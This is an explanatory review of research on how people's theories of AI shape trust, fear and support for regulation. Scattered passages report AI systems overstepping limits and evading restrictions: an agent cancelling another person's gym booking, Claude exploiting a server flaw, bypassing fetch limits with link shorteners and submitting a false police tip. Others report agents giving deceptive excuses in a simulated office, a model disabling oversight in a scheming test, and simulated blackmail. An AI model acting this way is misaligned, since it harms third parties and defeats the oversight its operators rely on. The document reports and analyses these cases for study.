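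The experiments were unlikely to detect an effect of fear on support for bans, so their results are weak evidence that people can become more afraid of AI without wanting stricter rules. In Experiment 1, perceived harm and support for bans had a correlation of 0.51. Even if fear explained the whole correlation, a rise of 0.28 in fear would raise support for bans by only about 0.14, and the actual rise was 0.12. Experiments 3 and 4 had more people but produced smaller changes in fear, so any effect on support for bans would have been smaller too.

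The bans also didn't match the description well. One was on AI-enhanced humans and another on sentient AI, and neither would stop an assistant from switching itself on. Pauketat and colleagues cite *Can we control it?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017), which did find more support for halting robotics research among people who had read about autonomous robots.

### What a fictional assistant can show

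All participants in the experiments read something about Corion's autonomy or sentience, so we can't tell whether reading about autonomy alarmed people or reading about its absence reassured them. This matters because people usually offer "it has no goals" as a reassurance.

The autonomous Corion also differed from the other one in several ways at once. It had its own goals, it acted without being asked, and nobody else controlled it. Real products seldom combine all three. An agent that spends an hour booking a holiday acts without supervision, but at somebody's request. The experiments don't show which of these qualities people find threatening, so we can't use them to predict how people would react to such an agent.

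Asking about AI in general probably made the effects smaller. A few sentences about one fictional assistant are a weak reason to change one's mind about a whole technology, so it is surprising that they had any effect. If the researchers had asked whether people would let Corion read their email, the two groups might have differed much more. But the worst thing Corion did was neglect its maths, so some people might have found the autonomous version charming.

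### If it wants nothing, what could it do?

The usual reassurance is that machines have no wants, and that only something with wants would do what nobody asked for. On this view, an AI system will do what people tell it, and any danger must come from them.

"Wanting" covers several things that usually go together in a person. Someone who wants coffee feels a desire for it and acts to get it without being told. A thermostat feels nothing, and the householder chooses the temperature. But the thermostat's behaviour is still directed at an end, because it runs the furnace whenever the room is too cold, whatever the cause. If someone leaves a window open in January, it will burn fuel all night and run up a large heating bill that nobody asked for.

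So the argument only works if "wants" changes meaning partway through. Machines plausibly have no wants in the sense of felt desires, but the claim that only something with wants will do unrequested things is plausible if having wants means behaving in pursuit of an end. A machine can pursue an end without feeling anything, and its user can supply that end.

*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) describes an incident from August 2026 that shows how this can go wrong. A man asked his AI agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent did so by cancelling another member's reservation through an unprotected connection to the booking system, and it couldn't undo the cancellation. The man had supplied the goal, but he had not asked the agent to cancel anyone's reservation.

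Anthropic reached a similar judgment in September about more serious incidents during its cybersecurity tests. It called Claude's actions misaligned, but wrote that the models always kept to their assigned exercises and sometimes tried to stop. When researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions.

The gym request was ordinary, though someone who believes that AI has no goals could blame these cases on bad instructions. People leave out most of what they don't want because a human assistant would already know it. For example, people who ask an assistant to book a restaurant table don't add that it mustn't displace another customer.

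The reassuring argument is partly right. A system that pursues only the goals people give it has no reason to act when it has no task, and a system that pursued its own projects for months would be harder to control. If AI systems really have no goals of their own, there is less reason to worry about the second kind of system, but that has little bearing on what they do while carrying out a request.

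The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to discuss a machine's goals without first deciding what it feels. *The Intentional Stance* (1987) describes several ways to predict what something will do. We can take the physical stance and use the laws of physics to predict that an alarm clock will fall if we drop it. We can take the design stance and assume that the clock works as its makers intended, so it will ring at seven. Or we can take the intentional stance, where we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly. Hardly anyone could predict a chess computer's next move from its circuits or code, but any chess player can predict that it will take an undefended queen.

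Dennett thought that having beliefs and desires amounts to being a system whose behaviour this method reliably predicts. Others disagree, including Searle, who held that computers only behave as if they had beliefs and desires. We needn't settle this to judge risk, because the chess program threatens the queen whichever view is right.

The intentional stance can also be uninformative. Dennett's example is a lectern, which we could describe as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilized world and wanting to stay there. This description predicts that the lectern won't move, which we already knew. "The chatbot wants to help me" may be equally uninformative if it predicts nothing beyond what follows from "its developers trained it to give answers that people like".

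### Reading goals into outputs

AI safety researchers often describe models in terms of goals. They call an AI system "scheming" when it covertly and strategically pursues goals that people don't want it to have. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) warn that research on scheming may be repeating the mistakes of researchers who tried to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s.

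The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Her trainers raised her like a child and recorded her most impressive feats, without checking how often such combinations might occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for him among wild chimpanzees, and he documented every exchange. He found that Nim's trainers were unconsciously prompting his signs, and that Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was repeated begging for an orange. After Terrace published these results, the field lost its funding.

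Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, see similar faults in research on scheming. It relies heavily on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, and uses words such as "understand" and "intend" without specifying what would count as evidence for them. In one experiment they discuss, researchers gave a model a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, and told it to "Make sure you achieve YOUR goal at all costs". When the model then learned that its developers had a different goal, it sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism. People who hear that an AI disabled its oversight to protect its goals, but not that it had been given this instruction, will imagine a much more independent machine.

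The critics accept that AI systems could scheme, but dispute how much evidence a claim about goals needs. They want stricter methods because they take the danger seriously. They list reasons to expect scheming in principle, including that training can reward the wrong behaviour and that the training text is full of people scheming. They also write that AI agents already form goals nobody gave them, as when an agent working on a coding problem decides to download a software library.

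Even the story of Nim doesn't count against talk of goals. Terrace thought that Nim might simply keep signing until he got food or tickles, and in that explanation, Nim has a goal. It was better than the explanation that he was using grammar because it predicted his constant repetition of signs.

On Dennett's view, describing an AI system as having goals can be justified if it predicts behaviour that simpler descriptions miss. One good test is how the system responds to an obstacle. In 1890, the psychologist William James compared Romeo, who wants Juliet, with iron filings drawn to a magnet. Both move straight towards their object, but if something blocks the way, the filings press against it and Romeo finds another route. Similarly, an agent that can't open a file might repeat the same command or open something irrelevant if it is malfunctioning, but an agent pursuing a goal will look for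 another way to get the file's contents.

Safety researchers have not settled whether AI systems will fail by systematically pursuing unintended goals or by taking nonsensical actions that further no goal. *The Hot Mess of AI*, a February 2026 paper summarized on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, addresses this question. The answer affects which precautions make sense. A limit that stops 99% of random blunders may stop a far smaller share of the actions of a system that keeps trying until it finds a gap.

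Taraz and colleagues show how researchers can study such behaviour without making claims about a model's inner life. They simulated an office where AI agents assigned work for their employees. Private messages revealed that two employees, Alice and Carol, each refused to work with a colleague who had harassed them, although one of them had to. The agents had instructions to keep private matters private, but another agent kept pressing them for reasons. Of the 140 agents that ran on freely downloadable models, 135 tried to avoid the colleague, and 107 of those gave false reasons or presented a true consideration as though it were the real reason.

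The researchers count this as deception because they define deception as systematically trying to make another believe something false. The word "systematically" keeps the idea of pursuing an end, but the definition doesn't require conscious intention. They also ran the kind of control that Summerfield and colleagues call for. In one version, a colleague's request for a meeting gave Alice's agent a possible excuse. Agents did not use the excuse when Alice had no reason to avoid anyone, so they had no general habit of citing meetings.

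The experiment can't show how often agents would deceive people in a real office. Its designers deliberately gave honesty a downside, and an agent that neither lied nor revealed the secret had to either give in or refuse to explain itself.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes unintended actions that Claude took on real websites and servers. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted sensitive forms that it should not have. It also got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

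The form that attracted the most attention belonged to the Philadelphia police. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, it filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam in the website's records, and nobody forwarded it to the police, who learned of it from Anthropic 81 days later.

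Anthropic wrote that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. Anthropic is also changing how it trains Claude.

A reader who believes that AI has no goals would call the tip an accident. On this view, Claude was told to act on web pages and did so with no wish to mislead the police, so the risk is low and the remedy is better instructions. This explanation fits the tip quite well, since the task seems to have invited Claude to make something up. According to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, Anthropic agrees that clearer limits on the tasks might have prevented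 some of the failures, but points out that people give AI unclear tasks every day.

The same reader would have more trouble with the link shorteners. The fetch tool already had limits, and Claude found a way past them. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in its report "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" (quoted in Fortune). Someone who thinks of Claude as a tool without goals would expect it to stop at a restriction, and might not check what it does next.

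An anthropomorphic reader would say that Claude lied to the police about a murder. A person who did that would be malicious or badly disturbed, and we would not trust them with anything important. This reader would therefore see a high risk in every use of Claude and want Anthropic to withdraw the model or reform its character. The workarounds would not surprise this reader, but they might waste time looking for a motive. The task is enough to explain the tip, since the same instructions on a page for ordering pizza might well have led Claude to order a pizza.

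A system-level reader would ask how an invented tip could reach a police website. The software chose pages at random, the task set no clear limits, Claude could submit forms, and nothing stopped it from submitting this one. Suppose that agents carry out 100,000 such tasks and that one in 1,000 ends with a harmful form. An automatic check that catches 95% of those 100 forms would leave 5. The obvious remedies are to let agents practise on copies of websites and to require approval before they submit anything. Switching off live internet access is a similar remedy, and it works whether or not Claude has goals.

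However, anyone who designs such barriers has to predict how Claude will respond to them. If Claude tends to look for other routes, the designer has to look for them first, by asking what Claude is trying to achieve and how else it could do so. This means taking the intentional stance, but it doesn't require believing that Claude felt frustrated by the fetch tool.

It is unclear how strong the tendency is. Rijo points out that Anthropic did not publish how many incidents there were, how many transcripts it reviewed, or in what share of runs Claude behaved this way. Without those figures, the cases are open to the objection that Summerfield and colleagues make to anecdotes about apes. If Claude met 10,000 restrictions and worked around four of them, "persistence" would be a misleading description of its usual behavior, though the owners of those four websites might still find the word accurate.

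## What changes when people are told how a model works

Even if wrong theories of chatbots distort people's judgment of risk, explaining how chatbots work may not correct it. Someone could learn that a language model predicts the next token and still trust, fear and use it exactly as before. Several experiments have tested what changes when people get an explanation, or when the same explanation is worded differently.

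### Machines, tools and companions

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, made three videos, each under five minutes long, that present language models as machines, tools or companions. In November 2024, they randomly assigned 470 American adults with little knowledge of AI to watch one of the videos or none. All three videos had the same narrator, similar graphics and a passage about learning from huge amounts of text, but each also had a section based on a different one of Dennett's three stances.

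The machine video teaches next-token prediction. The narrator asks viewers to complete "My favorite summer activity is going to the..." and explains that a model would pick one of the most likely words, such as "beach" or "mountains". The tool video covers uses for models and tips on writing requests. In the companion video, the model appears as a robot instead of a box, and the narrator compares it to a close friend who cares about the user.

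Participants then rated how capable language models are of 40 things, including remembering, having intentions and feeling tired, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (highly). Psychologists use the term *mind attribution* for how far a person credits something with mental capacities. Across all four groups, ratings averaged 4.60 for cognitive capacities such as reasoning, 1.75 for emotional ones and 1.12 for physiological ones. Most people evidently thought models could think fairly well but felt very little and didn't get tired.

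The companion video raised the average rating across all 40 capacities to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other three groups. Its viewers gave higher ratings for both cognitive capacities (5.00 compared with 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 compared with 1.62). The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned. Some viewers may still have been repeating the video rather than changing their minds, because the instructions asked them to answer partly from what they had just learned.

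The machine video did not lower the ratings. The ratings for feelings were already near 1, the bottom of the scale, but the cognitive ratings could have fallen a long way. Perhaps viewers saw no conflict between predicting words and knowing things. The narrator also used some human-like terms, describing a stage called "context understanding" and a mechanism that helps the model "pay attention".

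The explanation made people like models more. Those who watched the machine video rated their overall feelings about models at 4.98 out of 7, compared with 4.48 for those who saw no video. They were also more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.15 compared with 4.70). One reason may be that the video's script covers probabilities and the amount of training text, and mentions how much influence models are having, but never mentions that models make things up.

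The tool video produced more trust in models' outputs than the companion video did (4.77 compared with 4.31), and the other two groups fell in between. This is contrary to the usual worry that anthropomorphic descriptions create too much trust. The closing lines may have contributed. The tool video ends on how to get reliable information from models, and the companion video on knowing when we can trust them, which suggests that sometimes we can't.

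Watching any of the videos made people more confident in their ratings of models' capacities (4.95 compared with 4.47). The three groups heard quite different accounts of what a model is, so this added confidence can't mean that they all came closer to the truth.

### Answers that contradict themselves

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues showed the same videos to a new sample of 604 people, again with a group that saw none, and also measured *reliance*, which means accepting or acting on a model's output. Participants answered eight factual questions with two options each, such as whether cockroaches or moon jellyfish went into space first. They were helped by Theta, the fictional model that Kim and colleagues had used to test clickable sources. Half of Theta's answers were right and half were wrong, and half of the answers in each group contradicted themselves. One contradictory answer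 included the claims that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, that the Jamaican government has completely banned diving there, and that several companies offer diving tours.

The researchers counted how often a participant's final answer matched Theta's. They had expected the videos to affect this, but the overall rate was between 74% and 77% in every group. The machine video made a difference only when Theta contradicted itself. Its viewers then agreed with Theta 57% of the time, compared with 62% overall and about 64% in the other three groups. When Theta was consistent, they agreed about as often as everyone else (87%, compared with 85% overall), so they had not become more suspicious of Theta's answers in general. The researchers planned this comparison before collecting the data, which makes a chance result less likely.

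This is the best evidence that explaining next-token prediction can change what people do. People who imagine a database or a knowledgeable person behind an answer have little reason to check that its end agrees with its beginning, but learning that the model writes the text one word at a time gives them more reason to check.

The effect was small, though. Each person saw four contradictory answers, so a difference of seven percentage points means that about one viewer in four rejected one more of them. Rejecting them didn't improve accuracy either, because a contradictory answer was as likely to be right as wrong. Across all groups, contradictions cut agreement with Theta from 85% to 62%, but accuracy stayed at about 45%. That is slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because the true answers were often surprising. Outside an experiment, a reader who noticed a contradiction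 could look the answer up, so the extra vigilance would be more useful.

Participants also rated ten of the original 40 capacities, and the companion video again raised the ratings. The average for five cognitive capacities, including reasoning, was 5.22, down from 5.58 nine months earlier. The average for five emotional capacities, including having intentions, was 2.19, almost unchanged from 2.14. Chen and colleagues suggest that the cognitive ratings may have fallen because people had become more familiar with the technology. But the first study had excluded people who said they knew a lot about AI, while the second excluded people who used chatbots more than twice a week. People who still seldom used chatbots in 2025 may have been less impressed by them to begin with, so the decline may not reflect a change in public opinion.

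Using Theta could weaken a video's message. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who used Theta before rating models' cognitive capacities gave an average rating of 5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who rated first. Ratings in the tool group fell similarly, from 5.33 to 4.79. A few minutes with an unreliable model lowered ratings by roughly as much as the companion video had raised them in the first study.

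How a chatbot behaves can have much larger effects than how it is described. For *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (2026), Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues had 58 people, mostly students, talk to versions of one chatbot instructed to be more or less warm and more or less competent. Going from the least to the most competent version raised trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale, five times the gap between the tool and companion videos. Going from the coldest to the warmest raised trust by only 0.6 points, but made the chatbot seem 1.3 points more human-like. Competence had no clear effect on how human the chatbot seemed.

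The comparison with the videos is not quite fair, because each person used every version of the chatbot and could see the contrast, and the least competent version was deliberately bad. Still, the results suggest that users' recent experience with a model can counteract an explanation of its limits.

### The same facts in different words

Many critics of AI hype want to change the words people use about AI because, they argue, verbs such as "thinks" and "decides" lead readers to trust machines too much. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) tested this claim. One of the researchers was Emily Bender, who co-wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper.

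Researchers invented 16 products in eight pairs, such as two personal assistants or two legal advisers, and wrote a human-like pitch and a plain one for each product. Each of 954 people saw all eight pairs, with one product in each pair described in human-like terms and the other plainly. When they chose the product they would trust more for their own use, they picked the human-like description 2,544 times and the plain one 2,441 times. The human-like share was 51%, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points if we treat the choices as independent. Any overall increase in trust from human-like wording was tiny.

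The wording seemed to matter for some products. People preferred the human-like pitches for personal assistants in both rounds of the study, though each round used a different kind of human-like language. They preferred the plain-language pitch for a legal adviser called Judy. With so many comparisons, a few such differences would appear by chance. In their comments, people mostly explained their choices by citing the product and what could go wrong. One trusted AI more with carrying goods than with carrying people, and another preferred a system for hobbies to one that handled money.

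Plain language also misled a few readers. The plain pitch for Cameron, an email assistant, replaced "artificial intelligence" with "automatic pattern matching". One participant wrote that they would trust Cameron with their data "more than any AI". The more accurate description had made a person who was wary of AI less cautious.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used much longer texts and asked about wider consequences. Between January and May 2026, 815 Americans read seven or eight pages of published articles. Four groups read about either language models or recommendation systems (the software that suggests films on Netflix or products on Amazon), described in either human-like or plain language. For example, the plain version replaced "how they think and make the decisions they do" with "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth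 group read unedited articles about the dangers of AI, including a feature on the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings and Anthropic's report on simulations in which models resorted to blackmail.

Before and after reading, everyone answered questions about who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of AI, whether it will replace workers, how well testing can make it safe, and whether it is good for society. The table shows the change in the average answer on three topics, each measured on a five-point scale.

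| Articles about | Agreement that humans may lose control | Confidence in safety testing | Belief that AI is good for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | −0.29 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Language models, plain wording | −0.41 | +0.27 | +0.13 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | −0.75 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | −0.69 | +0.13 | +0.05 |
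| The dangers of AI | −0.14 | −0.32 | −0.40 |

The human-like and plain versions had nearly the same effects. Hou and colleagues compared them using Bayes factors, which measure how probable the results are if the wording had no effect, relative to how probable they are if it had a plausible one. For belief that AI is good for society, the results were about eight times as probable if the wording had no effect. The evidence favoured no difference on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other, belief about whether AI will match human teachers.

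After people read the articles about danger, their average rating of AI's impact on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85, and their confidence in safety testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85. The second drop probably understates the articles' effect, because the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after, and the average rose in all four other groups. Compared with those groups, readers of the danger articles ended up about half a point less confident.

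### Why the companion video worked and the wording did not

The companion video changed what people thought of models, while human-like wording barely did. The most likely reason is that the video's narrator made new claims, crediting models with empathy, social intelligence and a personality. Inie and colleagues and Hou and colleagues tried to keep the facts the same and change only the wording. Reading that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind a model teaches people much the same thing as reading that nobody fully understands how it thinks. People may take in a text's claims about AI and pay little attention to its verbs.

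The articles about danger fit this explanation but don't prove it. Hou and colleagues kept the articles' original wording, including any human-like language, and did not test a plain version. An account of a model blackmailing an executive might be less frightening if it described only the text the software produced, but it might not be, because the executive would still receive the email.

The experiments also measured different things. Chen and colleagues asked whether models have mental capacities, which was the topic of the companion video. Hou and colleagues asked about jobs, blame and safety testing, and a reader has to draw several conclusions to get from "the model thinks" to any of those. Effects tend to shrink over those steps. For example, a description of the assistant Corion greatly changed how autonomous it seemed but only slightly changed how much people feared AI. Human-like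 wording might have had a clear effect if Hou and colleagues had asked whether a model can think. Participants in the product study were also comparing two different products, and the differences between the products probably mattered more to them than the style of the pitches.

Too little reading can't explain why wording had so little effect, because Hou and colleagues' participants read for far longer than five minutes, and the researchers counted answers only from those who passed a comprehension test. However, the companion video had more human-like elements, including a robot figure and a narrator who calls models "social and intelligent beings". None of these researchers presented the same message as both a video and a text, so we can't tell how much the pictures and voice added.

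Each experiment on descriptions took place in a single session, so none can rule out that years of headlines about thinking machines have an effect that a few pages do not. Most participants had also heard such language before, so a plain text had to counteract what they had already read.

### Explaining the mechanism and stating the risk

An explanation might help more when paired with a warning. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 500 people in an experiment on using chatbots for health information. One group saw only a standard disclaimer. The other four went through cards describing the risks of language models, either in general or specifically for health. Two of these groups first saw cards explaining how models work and linking each mechanism to the risks it creates. Everyone then looked at sample conversations about topics such as diabetes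 and loneliness.

The design follows the mental models approach to risk communication. The warnings reduced trust in models for health information (*d* = 0.45). Someone who saw them would be less trusting than someone who saw only the disclaimer about 62% of the time. Warnings about health reduced trust more than general ones. Adding the explanation had no clear effect on trust (*p* = 0.071), though a small one remains possible. It also had no clear effect on how confident people felt about deciding when to rely on a model (*p* = 0.773).

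On average, the warnings did not make people more confident in those decisions either. People who did better on two questions about AI became more confident, while those who get less enjoyment from thinking hard became less confident. After the warnings, people still preferred a language model to a search engine for emotional companionship.

Explaining next-token prediction is unlikely to do much by itself to correct the public's view of AI risk. The explanation made viewers in Chen and colleagues' study like models more, and Zhou and colleagues found no clear benefit from adding it to warnings. One reason may be that the mechanism leaves out what people most need to know. In the clinic example, Ana and Ben could both watch the machine video, accept all of it and still disagree about how often the chatbot would be wrong.

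Lower trust is also a poor measure of whether people have understood a risk. Suppose a chatbot answers 90% of general health questions correctly but only 60% of questions about drug doses. A group of patients asks it 100 questions of each kind and accepts 80% of its answers to both, so they accept 120 right answers and 40 wrong ones. After a general warning, they accept 60% of both kinds of answer. After a specific warning about doses, they still accept 80% of the general answers but only 30% of the answers about doses.

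| Message | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 120 | 40 |
| General warning | 90 | 30 |
| Warning about doses | 90 | 20 |

Either warning leads the patients to reject 30 right answers, but the specific one prevents twice as many mistakes. A survey of overall trust might not show this difference. To find it, researchers would have to give people answers of both kinds and see which they accepted.

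Explaining the mechanism may still help people foresee what kind of mistake a model will make. The woman who wanted a book on the history of her village might be less easily fooled by an invented title. The studies here did not ask people to predict such errors. They mainly measured trust, reliance and beliefs about models, which are poor indicators of whether someone fears that AI will cause large-scale harm. A person can distrust a chatbot's facts without thinking it dangerous to humanity, or rely on it every day and still worry about its successors.

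Hou and colleagues came closest to measuring that fear with their questions about losing control of AI. They found no clear evidence that the articles about danger changed the answers, but their method made a change hard to detect. Before the reading, they asked about mild concerns, such as whether people may rely too much on AI. Afterwards, they asked about stronger ones, such as whether humans may become unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in every group, presumably because the later statements were harder to accept. It fell least among those who had read about the dangers, so the articles probably made them more worried than they would otherwise have been.

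The same figures suggest that an explanation can also raise fear. Agreement fell by about 0.35 points among people who had read about language models and by 0.72 among those who had read about recommendation systems. Judging from the published *p*-values, this gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Human-like wording shifted the answers by only about 0.03 points, with a margin of error of 0.11. The study had no group that read nothing, so the articles on recommendation systems may instead have calmed people by making them think of AI as software that suggests films.

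Readers of both versions of the articles on language models learned that nobody fully understands why these models work as well as they do. They were then asked whether they agreed that AI systems may increasingly act in ways that nobody fully understands, and those who agreed were applying what they had just read. An honest explanation of how language models work has to include how much their developers don't know, and some people will reasonably find that more worrying than being told the models are "autocomplete".

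## Whether beliefs about models predict trust, worry and support for rules

In the experiments on videos and wording, people judged AI just after hearing a researcher's account of it, whereas outside the laboratory they judge it by ideas they already have. Surveys can show whether those ideas correlate with trust, worry and support for rules, but they can't easily show whether the ideas cause these attitudes.

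### What 960 people thought could go wrong

In August 2025, Li and colleagues asked their 960 American participants about an imaginary chatbot called Waso. They wrote 24 short scenarios, many based on real incidents, in which Waso fails. In one, you ask Waso for a nut-free recipe for a friend with a nut allergy, and the recipe includes a cereal that contains nuts. In another, you ask what to do about your dog's diarrhoea, and Waso recommends putting the dog down and lists clinics that will do it.

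The 24 scenarios cover 12 kinds of failure, including invented facts, biased data, malicious use and problematic data collection. Eight experts in responsible AI checked them, four per scenario, and did not always agree on the kind of failure. For 21 of the 24, at least three of the four experts agreed with the researchers about what had gone wrong. The researchers discussed the other three and moved two of them to a different category.

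Each participant saw one scenario. About half read only the situation and said what might go wrong. The rest also read about the failure and said how likely such a failure was. Everyone then described a possible consequence.

Of the people who had to imagine a failure, 28% described poor or unsatisfactory output, and 27% described invented facts. Hardly anyone mentioned problematic data collection, malicious use or developers' silence about what a model can't do. The few participants who did not use generative AI brought up data collection more often, and one of them called the technology "built on the theft of intellectual properties and plagiarism". Some users had a much more positive view, including one who felt that AI was "non biased and fact based".

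Li and colleagues' conclusion that people often overlook failures that begin with developers is plausible, but the way they posed their question makes the gap look larger than it is. They asked participants what could go wrong in one particular situation, and someone thinking about a friend's allergy will mention nuts, even if she also knows that developers copied books without permission. Only 3 of the 24 scenarios concerned data collection. In one of them, the user asks Waso for fun places nearby and it gives a stranger's name, email address and phone number, which few people would guess from the first half of the story. Most scenarios also cast the participant as the user, and people don't readily imagine themselves as the wrongdoer.

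The answers about consequences are more informative about whether risk judgments depend on a theory of the machine. Two scenarios illustrate the same kind of failure, a lapse of common sense. People worried about spreading false beliefs in the one where Waso answers that no African country begins with K, and about injury in the one where it recommends the cereal. People who had read only the situation named much the same risks as those who had also read what Waso did wrong. Both groups seem to have considered what the chatbot was for and the harm a mistake could do, which doesn't require any idea of how the mistake comes about.

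Participants mostly thought the failures and consequences were likely. In an earlier survey by Tolsdorf and colleagues, which asked about a standard list of chatbot risks, people thought most of the risks were unlikely. Li and colleagues suspect that the stories caused the difference. If so, a survey's format can substantially affect perceived risk, even when people's theories stay the same.

When asked who should deal with the harms of generative AI, 49% of participants named governments and regulators, 47% named AI companies, 12% named users and 7% named the general public. Participants could name more than one group, and 30% wanted a joint effort. One participant chose the companies because "They built it." Although participants rarely mentioned what developers do wrong, many held developers responsible.

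These percentages do not describe the whole country. Li and colleagues advertised the survey as a study of attitudes to generative AI, and 93% of participants used it. In the sample, 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of American adults in a Pew survey. Users had mostly positive opinions of the technology and non-users mostly negative ones, so a more representative sample would probably have given more negative answers.

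### Crediting ChatGPT with a mind

In July 2023, the psychologist Clara Colombatto and the neuroscientist Steve Fleming asked 300 Americans whether ChatGPT could be conscious. People answered on a scale from 1 to 100, where 1 meant complete confidence that ChatGPT was not conscious, according to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*. The average answer was about 26, and 67% of people answered above 1. The University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* (2024) summarizes the result as "Most people say yes", but the 67% includes people who were nearly sure that ChatGPT wasn't conscious. In Poland, *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* used the same scale with 1,736 people and found that 74% answered above 1.

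The more often the Americans used ChatGPT, the more consciousness they attributed to it. Colombatto had expected the opposite because she thought regular users would come to see it as a tool. She told McKenzie (2024), in *Tool or conscious entity?*, that it was unknown which caused the other. Talking to ChatGPT may make it seem conscious, or people who already think it conscious may enjoy talking to it more.

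*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) tested whether seeing a mind in ChatGPT makes people follow its advice. In the summer of 2024, 410 Americans answered 40 questions about which of two countries has the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw one attributed to ChatGPT and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, and it was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants themselves. When the advice contradicted them, participants switched 58% of the time, which left their scores almost unchanged.

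People who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT did not take more of its advice. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.10), and the results were about 50 times as likely if there was no link as if there was a positive one. These people did say they trusted ChatGPT more in general (a correlation of 0.25), so a survey of trust alone would have been misleading evidence that belief in machine consciousness makes people rely on machines.

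Participants also rated ChatGPT on ten capacities related to intelligence, such as planning and memory, and ten related to experience, such as fear and happiness. The average ratings were 59 out of 100 for intelligence and 12 for experience. People who rated its intelligence higher took more advice. Among those who thought it felt nothing, people who rated its intelligence 10 points higher switched about 3 percentage points more often. People who rated its capacity for experience higher took less advice. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that a machine with emotions may seem volatile or biased, at least as a source of facts. The result might be different for advice about a marriage.

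Other factors could explain these correlations. People who use companion apps such as Replika credited ChatGPT with more consciousness and took less of its advice. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that this group alone could account for about half of the small negative correlation. People who know little geography have good reason to take ChatGPT's advice, and may also rate it as more intelligent because it seems to know facts such as the population of Colombia. That would link ratings of intelligence to advice-taking even if the ratings had no effect on anyone's choices.

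Companion apps may also help explain the earlier finding about use. When the second study asked separately about chatbots, companion apps and voice assistants such as Siri, only the use of companion apps was associated with attributing consciousness to ChatGPT. Frequent use of ordinary chatbots had no clear association once use of the other two was held fixed.

### Knowing less and using more

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people who understand AI less are keener to use it, both in a comparison of 27 countries and in six further studies. In four informal polls, between 64% and 74% of respondents predicted the opposite, and all 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at customers who know more about AI.

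In one of these studies, 401 people took a 17-question test of their knowledge of AI and said how often they had used five kinds of AI tool in the past six months. Those with lower scores had used the tools more. The published test statistic implies a correlation of about −0.28.

Tully and colleagues argue that people who know less about AI are more likely to find it magical. If you don't know how software could predict which jokes people will laugh at, you may assume it has a sense of humour and feel some awe. Someone who knows about pattern matching is less impressed. As this explanation predicts, the result reversed for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, where people who knew more were keener to use AI.

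The result applies less to language models than the title suggests. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) reanalyzes the data on the 401 people and separates writing assistants such as ChatGPT from the other tools (image generators, productivity software, design services and health apps). The link is strong for the other tools. The estimated chance that someone had never used a given tool rises from 50% for people with very low scores to 82% for people with very high ones. For writing assistants, it rises only from 27% to 35%.

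Evidence of a link for writing assistants depends on which variables the analysis adjusts for. The link is not statistically significant when Inouzhe Valdes adjusts for age, income, general knowledge, gender and a liking for autonomy. It is significant with the original study's adjustments, which leave out age and income but include readiness to adopt technology. Neither set of adjustments is obviously the right one.

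In these studies, people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it than people who knew more, even though they feared it more and thought it less capable and less ethical. Campaigners who want people to be careful with AI therefore may not be able to rely on fear to keep them away from it.

Tully and colleagues warn companies that explaining AI may reduce its appeal. Yet the video about next-token prediction made Chen and colleagues' viewers like language models more. A five-minute video may not have the same effect as years of learning about AI, and people who like language models more may not use them more. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that teaching people about AI would have the effect the correlation suggests. People who already know a lot about AI differ from others in many ways that a lesson would not change.

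### Perceived risk, trust and support for bans

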